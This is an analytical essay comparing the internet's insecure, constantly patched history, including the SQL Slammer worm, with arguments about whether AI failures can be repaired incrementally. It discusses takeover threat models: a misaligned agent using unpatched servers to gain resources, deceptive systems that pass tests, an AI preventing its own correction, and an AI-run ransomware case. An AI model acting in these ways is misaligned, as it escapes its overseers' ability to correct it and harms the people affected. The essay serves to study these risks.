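# The insecure, constantly patched internet as evidence on whether society can muddle through AI failures

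## How an insecure internet is kept running

The internet consists of many separately run networks that exchange data under a common set of rules, the TCP/IP protocols, which the research agency of the US Defense Department began to develop in the early 1970s. Its designers gave it almost no protection against hostile users, who later began to attack it. People can nonetheless bank, trade and run hospitals over it because many others work full time on repairs. They look for flaws in software, warn its makers, write corrections, install them (often late) and clean up after successful attacks. Nobody has rebuilt the whole network to make it secure. Coping with a problem through small repairs, without redesigning the system that causes it, is called muddling through.

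AI systems also fail in ways their makers did not foresee, and no one knows how to build one that never will. The internet has kept working for decades despite being insecure. Does that show that societies can survive AI failures as well?

In *Why Internet Security Is So Bad*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2019) agreed with two essays arguing that internet security is terrible but does not affect people enough to matter. He worried, however, that this would change once computers act on their own and move things in the physical world, because bad security would then cause deaths as well as data loss. Anyone who takes comfort about AI from the internet's record has to address the possibility that its harms were mild for reasons that may not last.

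### A design without security

David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped design the internet's protocols, listed seven design goals in order of importance in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The first was that communication should continue when parts of the network failed. Next came support for several types of service, support for many kinds of network, and distributed management, so that no single body would have to run the whole network. Low cost and easy attachment of new computers ranked lower, and accountability, which meant keeping records of who used which resources, came last. Clark attributed this order to the network's military purpose, since a commander in wartime cares more about using whatever still works than about tracking who used it.

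In his 2013 commentary, Clark pointed out that the word "security" never appears in the list, and that nothing in the paper suggests failures might have malicious causes. He found this odd in retrospect and could no longer reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking. Around 2008, he had put security first in a list of requirements for a new internet architecture.

The internet's designers knew about bad behaviour. As early as December 1973, Bob Metcalfe warned users of the ARPANET, the Defense Department's forerunner of the internet, that their network was open to intruders (*The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*). Sites were used to relying on physical limits on who could get to a machine, and many people still used their own first names or initials as passwords. The network also admitted a much wider public than anyone had intended. Clark later told the *Washington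 Post* that the designers had known about untrustworthy people and "thought we could exclude them" (quoted in Bibliobytes' *Internet of Crime?*, 2015). That was a reasonable plan for a network of research sites, but not for one open to everybody. Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP, dates the lasting trouble to the arrival of the general public. He says in eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* that there may not be many bad actors among the newcomers, but there are enough to cause a lot of trouble. Firewalls, which organisations put between their own computers and everyone else's, were not part of the original design. People added them later, as they added shops, banks and databases.

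Clark's goals also shaped how the internet is repaired. Because attaching a computer was easy and no single body ran the whole network, a popular program could end up on a hundred thousand machines with nearly as many owners. When someone finds a flaw in the program, no central authority can fix every machine.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. On 22 May 2002 David Litchfield, a security researcher, found one in SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database product. A bank in Frankfurt had hired his firm to break into its servers, and the bank's staff had protected them so well that he needed a new way in. He then found several related flaws and wrote an *exploit*, a working method of using a vulnerability. The flaw was at that point a *zero-day*, meaning that the maker did not yet know of it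 or had not yet fixed it, so even the most careful customer had no fix to install.

Litchfield recounts in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* that he then sent the exploit to Microsoft with a short write-up and said nothing in public. Microsoft reproduced the fault and began work on a patch. He asked whether he could speak about it at Black Hat, a security conference that August, and Microsoft agreed, promising to have the patch ready in time. This procedure is called *coordinated disclosure*. The finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed time, now commonly 90 days, which gives the maker a chance to act before attackers know and a reason not to delay. Here the conference date served as the deadline.

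Microsoft (2002) published a security bulletin on 24 July, 63 days after the discovery. It rated the flaw critical, thanked Litchfield and urged administrators to install the *patch* immediately. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and each user must install it.

In his August talk, Litchfield demonstrated the exploit and warned that anyone who skipped the patch might be leaving a way in for the next big worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help). Publishing an exploit persuades administrators that a flaw is serious, but it also gives attackers a worked example. Whoever wrote the worm that came six months later used Litchfield's code as a template. In a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq four days after the outbreak, Litchfield (2003) guessed that his code had saved the worm's writer about twenty minutes, since the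 writer was clearly able to do without it. He was still undecided about publishing such code again, because he thought the next worm might bring down an emergency service and kill someone, and he did not want to have contributed.

Administrators then had to install the patch. It worked only on servers that already had an earlier package of updates, and administrators had to apply it in the right order with another Microsoft correction or take care not to overwrite it. The day after the first release, Microsoft amended the bulletin to add that the flaw also affected a related database engine, which it shipped inside other products such as Visual Studio, a package for programmers. So some owners probably had the vulnerable software without having chosen to run a database server.

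Litchfield guessed, from the systems his firm tested, that nine out of ten SQL Servers lacked the patch when the worm struck. Nobody ran a census, but Microsoft's own conduct fits his guess. InformationWeek's *Microsoft Was Vulnerable To Worm 2* (2003) reports that the Associated Press obtained internal emails showing the company had left many of its own servers unpatched, and that a spokesman conceded administrators "didn't get around to it when they should have". Schneier told the same reporters that network staff faced several patches a week from various makers and could not possibly keep up, and that SQL Server patches were error-prone and could make the program fail. Administrators who put off patching avoided a certain nuisance but risked an attack that might never come.

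### Ten minutes in January 2003

The attack came slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, six months and a day after the patch. The worm, later known as SQL Slammer or Sapphire, infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (David Moore, Vern Paxson and four colleagues, 2003). The researchers reconstructed the attack from the traffic that reached blocks of internet addresses they were monitoring. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and regarded this as a lower bound.

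The preliminary report *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. At that rate, a worm starting from one machine would reach 75,000 after about sixteen doublings, in under two and a half minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes, when the worm had filled so much of the network's capacity that its copies were interfering with one another. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate sixteen doublings take about ten hours, which is long enough for people to wake up, read a warning and respond.

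*Incident response* is the work of detecting, containing and recovering from an attack, and here the detection went very well. Microsoft (2003) reported learning of the attack at 9:30 on Friday evening, Pacific time (05:30 UTC), within minutes of the worm's start. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to such emergencies, published its advisory on the worm (2003) the same day. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic.

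Moore and colleagues found that the earliest blocking of Slammer began long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect, so it relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread. They called this the ideal case for blocking, because Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little else of importance. If the worm had travelled the way ordinary web pages do, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did. They concluded that defences against fast worms would have to be automatic, because no administrator could react in time.

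Only recovery remained. Slammer did its damage by clogging networks and disabling database servers, and it contained no instructions to destroy or steal anything. Airlines cancelled flights, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed. The data-entry terminals of the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington, also failed, and the staff went back to pen and paper. The switch to paper is a small example of *resilience*, the ability to keep working during a failure and to recover after it, and it did not depend on computer security.

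Some organisations disconnected from the internet. Jason Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that the investment bank where he worked cut off internet access for a week, on its security team's advice, while it patched the flaw. He helped to restore the systems and later added up the cost, which was millions of dollars. This was possible because in 2003 the bank could still function that long without the internet. Microsoft, meanwhile, offered free support and reissued the patch with an easier installer.

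Many more people installed the patch after Slammer than after the earlier warnings. Litchfield estimated that immediately afterwards only one SQL Server in ten still lacked it, and patched machines could not catch the worm again. He had also heard that Microsoft's database team stopped work on its next version to search the existing code for flaws. After that version was released, more than three years passed before anyone found a major flaw in it. It is unclear how much of this Slammer caused, because Bill Gates had ordered a company-wide push on security a year earlier. When Litchfield wrote his account in 2010, the worm was still circulating among machines that nobody had fixed.

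Much of this went well. The person who found the flaw acted conscientiously, the software's maker cooperated, a patch was out before the attack, and most of those affected recovered within days. But how bad it got was up to the worm's author, who was never identified and who left out anything destructive. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would likely have been far more severe with a malicious payload or a more widespread flaw. They added that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped spreading after ten minutes and lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines. Identifying the attack would then have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

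### Two views of how AI fails

On the *iterative view*, developers can make AI safe by deploying it in steps and fixing the failures that appear. They release a system to some users, watch what goes wrong, correct it, release it more widely and apply the lessons to the next system. Nobody has to foresee every failure, but failures must appear while they are still small, developers must be able to find corrections that hold, and the losses along the way must be bearable. Someone who takes this view can find Slammer encouraging. The failure was embarrassing and expensive, but most of the owners who had ignored the patch installed it within days, and the software's maker reviewed its code. On this reading, people learned from a mistake with bearable losses and would do so again with AI.

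The *single-shot premise* is the claim that the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable AI could not be recovered from, so its makers must get it right the first time. To fix a failure, somebody has to notice that something is wrong and still be able to switch the system off or change it, and an AI capable enough to work against its own correction might prevent that. Someone who accepts the premise can grant every success in the internet's record, because each of those failures left Microsoft, the network operators and the bank's security team free to do their jobs. They can also grant that developers will go on fixing the mistakes of weaker systems, but they deny that this practice prepares developers for the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable one. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI failures will worsen gradually, with bad but survivable ones arriving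 before any that are not, and on whether what people learn from the survivable ones still applies to the others. It is also possible to expect AI failures much worse than any worm and still think that societies would recover from the first of them.

### Analogy and terrain

People can use the internet's record in this disagreement in two ways, which are easy to confuse. They can use it as an *analogy*, arguing that repairing software resembles repairing AI. They can also treat the internet as the *terrain* on which a misaligned agent (an AI system that acts on its own towards goals its makers and users do not want) would operate.

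Several properties of Slammer's flaw made it repairable. Litchfield could trigger the fault at will, and so could Microsoft's engineers once he had told them how. The cause was that particular functions did not check the length of the data they received, and the patch added that check. Administrators could confirm the repair by looking up the version number of a single file. If a harmful tendency in an AI model can't be traced to a specific part of the model, and no simple test can show whether it is gone, then decades of successful patching are weaker evidence about AI than they appear. If developers have other means of correction that work about as well, the evidence regains some of its strength.

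The internet is the terrain on which a misaligned AI agent would operate, whether or not AI failures resemble security failures. The agent would be software on networked machines, and if it needed more computing power, money or access, it would have to get most of them over the network. It would find the same unpatched servers that human attackers find, maintained by the same overstretched people. The risk therefore depends on how much an attacker could do with the unpatched flaws available at any moment, and on whether the things that have kept human attackers from doing more would also restrain an AI.

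The same fact can count in opposite directions as analogy and as terrain. As analogy, Litchfield's guess that nine in ten servers lacked the patch is mild evidence for muddling through, because nine in ten were eventually patched. As terrain, it means that most of these machines were open to attack for six months and were protected only because nobody bothered to attack them. An objection can also affect one reading without affecting the other. Showing that developers cannot patch a neural network as they patch a database weakens the analogy but does not change the terrain.

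Slammer is also the closest example here to an attacker operating without human control. Nobody directed it after its release, and nobody could have called it off. It was very simple, a few hundred bytes of code that did the same thing on every machine, so operators could recognise its traffic and block it. An AI agent could presumably change its behaviour when it met a block, so the ease of cleaning up Slammer is weak evidence about how cleaning up after an AI agent would go. Healey reports that researchers have recently documented the first ransomware infection in which an AI ran the whole extortion operation.

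The systems at risk also change. In 2003 a clogged network meant cancelled flights and an emergency service working on paper, and a bank could disconnect for a week. Healey now expects the coming AI-run defences to leave out industrial controls, hospital equipment, satellites, weapons systems and home routers, among other things. Schneier's 2019 worry is also about what computers are connected to, and it would apply even if software makers became much better at patching.

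## The case that muddling through has worked

In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier (2019) repeated his worry about computers that can affect the physical world, but recommended *Cybersecurity is not very important*, an essay by Andrew Odlyzko, who was much less worried. Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who had earlier worked at Bell Labs, has argued since at least 2010 that small repairs are a sensible way to handle an insecure internet. He was writing about cybersecurity, but others have extended the argument to AI, some of them with explicit reference to the internet.

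### The disasters that did not come

Odlyzko (2010), in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, imagined a Martian who arrives on Earth, reads the press and the technical literature, and concludes that computer security is in crisis. The Martian would have concluded the same thing ten, twenty or thirty years earlier. Throughout that time, security professionals had been saying that a big disaster, such as the bankruptcy of a major bank, would finally make society take notice. Odlyzko compared the absence of such disasters to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark. He asked why none of the predicted disasters had happened and why the world in general was doing as well as it was.

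Luck could explain the absence of a catastrophe, since catastrophes are rare anyway, but it doesn't explain decades of growth on insecure systems nearly as well. Odlyzko noted that the world economy had done very well over the previous decade or more, even counting the crash of 2008 (which insecure computers did not cause). He added that people credited much of this to the same "terribly insecure" technology. This shows only that the technology's economic benefits exceeded the losses from its insecurity. A safer internet might have brought greater benefits, or it might never have spread so widely.

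By 2019 Odlyzko was puzzling over a third question: why had nothing terrible happened, when for decades people had left unused simple tools that would have made their systems safer without any redesign? He raised it in the later essay, which Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019) excerpts at length. He made a similar point in an interview with the magazine Communications of the ACM, saying that victims could have prevented most of the damaging attacks with measures that courses and books had taught for decades. Slammer fits the pattern, since the patch had been available for six months. Odlyzko concluded that if organisations skip well-known precautions year after year and come to little harm, the danger was probably smaller than the experts claimed, and the accountants who kept security budgets down were right. Most people would instead call the organisations negligent.

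That inference is reasonable for frequent, moderate losses, because an organisation soon finds out if it has spent too little, but it is much weaker for rare, large ones. Odlyzko himself mentioned companies that decided the risk did not justify strong security and then lost large databases of personal information. He said they now saw they had been wrong.

He also noted that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Fukushima meltdown and the 2008 financial crash were all far larger than online disasters, and he doubted that any computer failure had hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. Most of the prominent computer disasters came from ordinary programming bugs and operators' mistakes rather than attacks.

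### A tolerable level of insecurity

Odlyzko thinks the last half century has taught us that people cannot build complex systems that are secure, and that they could not live with such systems if they had them, because working life depends on bending rules. *Cybersecurity and its limitations*, an undated set of his slides, lists as a "major problem" of secure systems that secretaries could not forge their bosses' signatures. In his view, security is a means to other ends, and societies put up with a great deal of insecurity to pursue them. When he wrote in 2010, car accidents were killing more Americans each month than the attacks of 11 September had. On this view, a society needs to keep insecurity from rising above the level it is used to.

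The slides end with the prediction that we will "continue to live on the edge of intolerable insecurity". Muddling through might work in just this way. When losses rise, people spend more on protection until the losses are bearable again, and then they stop increasing their spending. Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that crime was moving online as the economy did, and that security spending was following at a measured pace, with no drastic redesign.

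On this reading, the optimistic case requires that harm provoke enough repair, not that insecurity be harmless. This is a stronger position than the title of the 2019 essay suggests, since it is compatible with any number of expensive incidents. But the harm must come in instalments small enough for people to react to, and someone who accepts the single-shot premise would reject the case on that point.

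### What held attackers back

Odlyzko offers seven explanations for the missing disasters. He supports them with examples and does not try to measure how much each one contributed.

Odlyzko begins with the internet's ties to the physical world. In 1996 John Perry Barlow published a declaration of independence for cyberspace, describing it as a realm where bodies do not live and governments have no authority. Odlyzko agreed that in such a realm a stolen password or a broken encryption key could do unlimited damage. But many real internet transactions end in the physical world, among banks, courts, police and people who already know each other, so a thief who changes a number in a database has not yet gained much. Cyberspace was supposed to offer an escape from the defects of ordinary human institutions, he wrote, but in practice those institutions made up for the defects of computers.

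Attackers also make mistakes and leave traces that let investigators reconstruct what they did. Even when criminals encrypt their messages, the pattern of who contacts whom reveals something. His best example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Whoever wrote it was skilled and well funded, yet security experts judged from the coding style, the variable names and the similarity to other programs that it was probably a joint American and Israeli operation. The program also got out of the Iranian facilities and spread elsewhere. Such traces may discourage people who fear punishment, but the centrifuges were still damaged, and nobody ever identified the author of Slammer.

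A gang leader may be clever enough to avoid mistakes, but he needs accomplices to turn a successful intrusion into a lot of money, for instance to launder it, and the larger the gang, the more likely someone is to do something stupid. This explains the limits of theft better than the limits of sabotage, since whoever wrote the Slammer worm needed no organisation, as far as anyone knows.

Another explanation is that society slows risky transactions down. Telegraphs, telephones and aeroplanes also made actions cheaper, faster and wider in their reach, and Odlyzko says people contained the dangers by reintroducing delays, which he calls speed bumps. His main example is electronic voting. Every system that officials had deployed turned out to be suspect, so they were adding a paper record that auditors could check afterwards. People have long tampered with paper ballots too, but in familiar ways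 that others know how to keep in check. The combination works better than the electronic part alone. Speed bumps of this sort protect transactions that can wait an hour or a week, but they did nothing to stop the Slammer worm.

His example of how *context* limits a forgery is the faxed signature. In the 1980s, while cryptographers were working on secure digital signatures, offices all over the world adopted signatures sent by fax, which were not secure at all. They worked because a forged fax can seldom do serious harm alone. A business deal usually also involves meetings, phone calls, emails and bank transfers, and the forger would have to fake enough of these too. Companies also don't rely on a fax for the final version of a large contract. Because a deal has several safeguards, the others remain in place when one fails.

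Odlyzko's oddest explanation is that messy systems are hard to explore. Although engineers learn to "build clean", he recommends building dirty, with many different systems that check one another, logs that an intruder can add to but not alter, and program code deliberately scrambled before release. He said in the interview that attackers seldom get into tangled software without leaving traces, and that they often make mistakes when they add their own programs. In the same answer, he called tangled code a risk that attackers continually exploit. So mess helps both attackers and defenders, and his examples don't show which it helps more.

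Finally, attackers have limited resources. Odlyzko knew of many weaknesses that specialists had long understood in principle but nobody had bothered to exploit. The unpatched SQL Servers of 2002 are a good example.

Some of these explanations concern the world around the attacker, such as paper ballots and the habits of people who handle contracts. Others concern the attacker's own human weaknesses, and Odlyzko had no reason to discuss whether an AI agent would share them.

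### What Odlyzko concedes

Odlyzko thinks cybersecurity is not very important, but when asked in 2019 about a crippling military attack, he answered that there will "surely be a 'Cyber Pearl Harbor'", at a time nobody can predict. He concedes the same in his essay. He stays calm because countries have suffered a physical Pearl Harbor and plenty of other disasters as large or larger. Since nobody can build secure systems, he thinks we can change only how often such events occur and how bad they are.

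He also holds that only sophisticated, well-resourced adversaries with ample time to prepare can launch massive attacks, which in practice means states and possibly terrorist and criminal organisations. Armies, intelligence agencies and the threat of retaliation have to deal with them. He thinks a shop or a school should no more be expected to withstand a hostile intelligence service than most citizens were expected to build their own fallout shelters. Ordinary organisations should take the standard precautions and keep backups that are hard to corrupt. Restoring a network takes much the same work whether a solar storm, a nuclear explosion in space or an attacker brought it down, so money spent on recovery is useful in every case. Engineers can prove that a small operating system of the kind that runs a backup is free of flaws, which they cannot do for a giant one.

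Adam Shostack, who works on software security, wrote of Odlyzko's essay *Cybersecurity is not very important* that he thought he agreed with it more than he disagreed. That is a fair response, since the essay's title is more extreme than its content. Odlyzko claims that a very bad online event would resemble disasters from which societies have recovered before. He is calm about massive attacks because he thinks very few people can mount one. A technology that let more people do so would weaken his argument, though it would not refute anything he said about the past.

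### Applying the record to AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, rely on the example of cybersecurity most openly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. They recommend resilience as the main strategy against catastrophic risks, with the main defences "downstream" of the AI model, where someone tries to do harm with it.

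Narayanan and Kapoor's example is phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for a marketing department or a thief, so training it to refuse harmful requests won't help much. Email filters, browser warnings and operating-system protections work whoever wrote the message. Defenders spent decades developing them against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen them against attackers who use AI. They expect the same defences to help against a misaligned system, because it would have to get past them too.

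"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we do not yet know whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. Its argument rests partly on how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive system might behave well in tests and badly once it has power. The paper treats deception as an important engineering problem, in which defenders have the advantage of being able to examine the system from the inside.

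The point about adoption is less reassuring because organisations don't always adopt technology so carefully. People can give a system an important role without deciding to. For example, Slammer's victims probably included people who had never chosen to run a database server.

The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's risks were unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which draws on the internet's record. When worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, they note, the response was not to restrict access to computers. Software makers paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their programs automatically, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Automated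 tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have also been freely available for years. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why language models that find flaws would call for emergency measures if society absorbed that change.

They acknowledge that it did not go smoothly. For a brief period the balance between attack and defence was "completely upset", and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Government help might have reduced the harm. They expect AI to upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They say that protecting these places will require investment and planning, and that the US government has a poor record on both.

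Odlyzko described a process that mostly runs by itself, with spending rising as losses do. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want someone to organise the repair in advance, and they admit that nobody has done enough of this. They are still fairly optimistic. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

Narayanan and Kapoor also face a dilemma that Odlyzko did not. Some measures that make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, such as releasing powerful models for anyone to download, would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. This will not satisfy someone who thinks there might be no chance to change course.

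Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, draws a more limited comparison. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), he writes that AI safety, like computer security, will come from many overlapping layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea. He adds that advances in finding software flaws would be of little use without an existing system for delivering patches, so developers have to build the equivalent for AI before they need it.

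His case for detecting misuse, which he considers more important than preventing it, is close to Odlyzko's point about traces. A colleague at Microsoft Research used to tell him that it is mainly the alarm, not the lock, that keeps burglars out of your house. If an AI model's only protection is that it refuses dangerous requests, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. If the developer also monitors requests and investigates suspicious ones, the attacker risks being caught with every attempt. Monitoring can also be more sensitive than refusal, since a false alarm takes some of an investigator's time but does not turn away an honest user.

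Barak goes further than the others in claiming that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people that does not act as they intend. He argues that the outcome depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present arsenal, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak thinks something like the present order can hold as long as the AI systems working for defence outweigh those working for attackers. He grants that a superintelligence with no rivals would succeed if it wanted to destroy humanity. He also thinks that safety will not solve itself, because AI is changing faster than the institutions that would have to adapt. His optimism therefore depends on having several superintelligences, most of them on our side, and the internet's history provides no example of that.

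Someone can reason this way and still think an AI takeover is quite likely. Developers might use patchy safety measures, make many foolish decisions, and still, with some luck, build AI systems that mostly do what people intend. Those systems would then outnumber the misaligned ones and could help people find and close security holes. This argument treats the internet as something AI systems would attack and defend, rather than as an analogy for AI safety.

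OpenAI has built a policy on the iterative view, which it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one jump. In that case, the only way to prepare would be to practise for that moment and treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Another passage, reproduced in *On OpenAI’s Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt and shows the company which threats arise in real use. This argument depends on AI improving gradually and needs no comparison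 with the internet, though it also favours releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting* (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history and said the post tilted it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint about the burden of proof would also apply to Odlyzko's accountants, though they were entitled to wait for evidence of serious harm because the harm, when it came, was bearable.

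OpenAI does not claim that AI failures will always be bearable. Its *AI progress and recommendations* describes the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic, and proposes that empirical study should inform decisions such as whether the whole field should slow down. The earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. For that to work, the company would have to recognise the shift in time.

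*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a more recent example. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, and the company paused access. It used what it had learned to build new tests, improve the model's training and monitor whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. This is a fair example of the method working, but it is the company's own account, and it concerns a case in which staff noticed the failures and could still switch the model off.

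### The argument in premises

None of these writers makes the whole argument from the internet to AI. Its strongest form is below. The first two premises are historical and rest mainly on Odlyzko's essays. The next four are forecasts, so someone can accept everything he says about the past and still reject the conclusion.

1. For decades people have depended on an internet that nobody knows how to make secure, and small repairs have kept the damage tolerable.
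2. Much of what kept it tolerable lay outside the software, in laws, paper records, backups and the limitations of the attackers.
3. Enough of this will still work when the attacker uses AI or is an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor assert it of downstream defences; extending it to the attackers' own limitations is a further inference.
4. AI will improve gradually enough that survivable failures come before any unsurvivable ones, and what people learn from the earlier failures will apply to the later. This is OpenAI's premise, and it contradicts the single-shot premise directly.
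5. Defenders will have more capable AI working for them than attackers do, as Barak's argument requires.
6. Companies and governments will do the repair work in time, whether because they planned to or because losses forced them.
7. Societies can therefore probably survive AI failures by repairing them as they appear, without first having to build a system that never fails.

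## The case that the internet's insecurity is a failure we could afford

Pessimists can accept that the damage from an insecure internet has been tolerable, but they disagree with optimists about why. They think that many repairs left the underlying faults in place, and that losses stayed bearable because the attackers were human and computers controlled little that could kill anyone.

elspood (2022), in *Security Mindset*, gives the most detailed version by someone who has worked on the repairs. The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. Its pseudonymous author has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since September 2000, and draws lessons from that work for *alignment*, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.

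### The client who blocked every attack

One organisation had elspood try to break into its systems every year, and each time elspood reported the same flaw in the same web forms. The flaw was cross-site scripting, in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a program in someone's browser. The lasting fix is to convert the text before the site shows it, so that a browser can only display it. The client instead wrote filters to catch whatever elspood had typed in the latest test. The next year elspood typed something else and got through, and the client made the filters more complicated. In elspood's view, airport staff make the same mistake when they have travellers take off their shoes and surrender their liquids, because an intelligent attacker will choose something the checks don't yet cover.

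The client could have believed it was learning from its mistakes, because it responded to every reported attack. Only someone who kept inventing new attacks could tell that the cause was still there, and the client happened to be paying such a person. This is a problem for the iterative view. If an AI developer trains a model not to repeat each bad answer that users report, the complaints may stop because the harmful tendency is gone, or because the model no longer shows it in the situations people complained about.

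But elspood's account of cross-site scripting also helps the optimists. The software industry needed a long time and many failed filters before it understood what a correct fix looked like. Lists of known attacks are therefore worth keeping, since one more example may reveal the underlying problem. Blocking attacks one at a time was part of how the industry found the remedy. elspood doubts that alignment researchers can learn this way, because they will have to imagine most failures in advance and the first real one "has a high chance of killing us". elspood gives little argument for this single-shot premise. Without it, cross-site scripting is an example of an industry slowly learning to fix a problem through repeated failures.

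### The remaining fifth

After a decade of failing to "solve" software security, elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible. For example, buffer overflows, such as the length-checking flaw that Slammer used, disappeared from web applications once programmers no longer directly controlled the computer's memory. elspood found solutions of this kind for roughly 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities.

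That figure is one practitioner's estimate, with no published count behind it, and it covers what companies could prevent, which is more than they do prevent. Four-fifths is still impressive, and it might be enough against an attacker who copies last year's methods. But an attacker who keeps looking needs only one flaw from the remaining fifth. elspood thinks that probably no more than a few substantial programs could go a year without paying out if their owners offered a million dollars for flaws.

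This kind of prevention also has a drawback, because it works by taking abilities away from programmers. elspood doubts that most AI researchers could work under such limits. Testing can't replace prevention. Even when teams manage, with great effort, to write tests that run 95 percent of their code, they still can't guarantee how the program will behave.

The essay concludes that software security is probably several orders of magnitude easier than alignment, and that "we haven't even succeeded at the former yet". The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first is a guess that elspood later qualified. In replies to readers, elspood called alignment "oblique or orthogonal" to software security in many ways, and could imagine people solving alignment first. If alignment is a different kind of problem rather than a harder version of the same one, failure at security is weak evidence of how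 hard alignment will be.

The internet's security record may still suggest how people will approach AI safety. elspood pointed out in the same replies that even the small community of security specialists had trouble spreading word of known flaws and their fixes. The average machine-learning engineer will therefore probably do very unsafe things for a very long time. This argument concerns people's habits and doesn't depend on how hard the two problems are relative to each other.

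### Who pays for a breach

A few of elspood's employers treated a security breach as a threat to the company's existence. elspood welcomed the attitude but privately had to reconcile it with the fact that "TJX is up". TJX, a retailer, suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price quickly recovered. The cost of a breach is often an externality, borne by consumers and other victims rather than the company, so spending little on security can be a sound business decision.

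This weakens Odlyzko's inference that if organisations skip precautions and suffer little harm, the danger was probably small. The inference works only when the organisation that skips the precaution also suffers the harm. TJX's accountants could have been right about the danger to TJX and wrong about the danger to its customers.

In a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy argued that banks can afford card fraud. The reader believed that thieves already had most people's credit card details, but had hardly ever heard of an acquaintance losing more than a thousand dollars, and banks can reimburse the money. Fraud costs the banks a tiny fraction of their yearly spending. A hundredfold increase would put them out of business, but the reader thought such an increase unlikely. This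 is a good argument about stolen cards, but it assumes that the number and power of fraudsters will not suddenly increase, and a pessimist about AI expects something like that to happen.

Schneier has spent decades waiting for an incident big enough to make lawmakers act. In *What Will It Take?* (2021), he lists several that were not enough. In 2015 Chinese military hackers took highly personal information about some 22 million Americans with security clearances from the government's personnel office. In 2017 they stole the records of 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. More recently, Russian intelligence got into thousands of sensitive networks. Still, he concedes that even the most spectacular failures "don't affect 99.9% of the country". The Equifax theft alone covered nearly half the population, so he must mean that hardly anyone noticed a difference in their lives.

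Schneier thinks insecurity persists because of incentives, not a lack of ideas. Engineers built more secure systems decades ago, such as the operating system Multics, but these lost out because buyers did not reward security, and newer ones fail for the same reason. In his account, companies' incentives will change only when politicians' incentives do, and that requires voters to demand it. Anger about hacks won't be enough to make them do so; they must also believe that something better is possible. He therefore wants engineers to demonstrate a secure network made of insecure parts, though he doesn't know whether anyone can build one.

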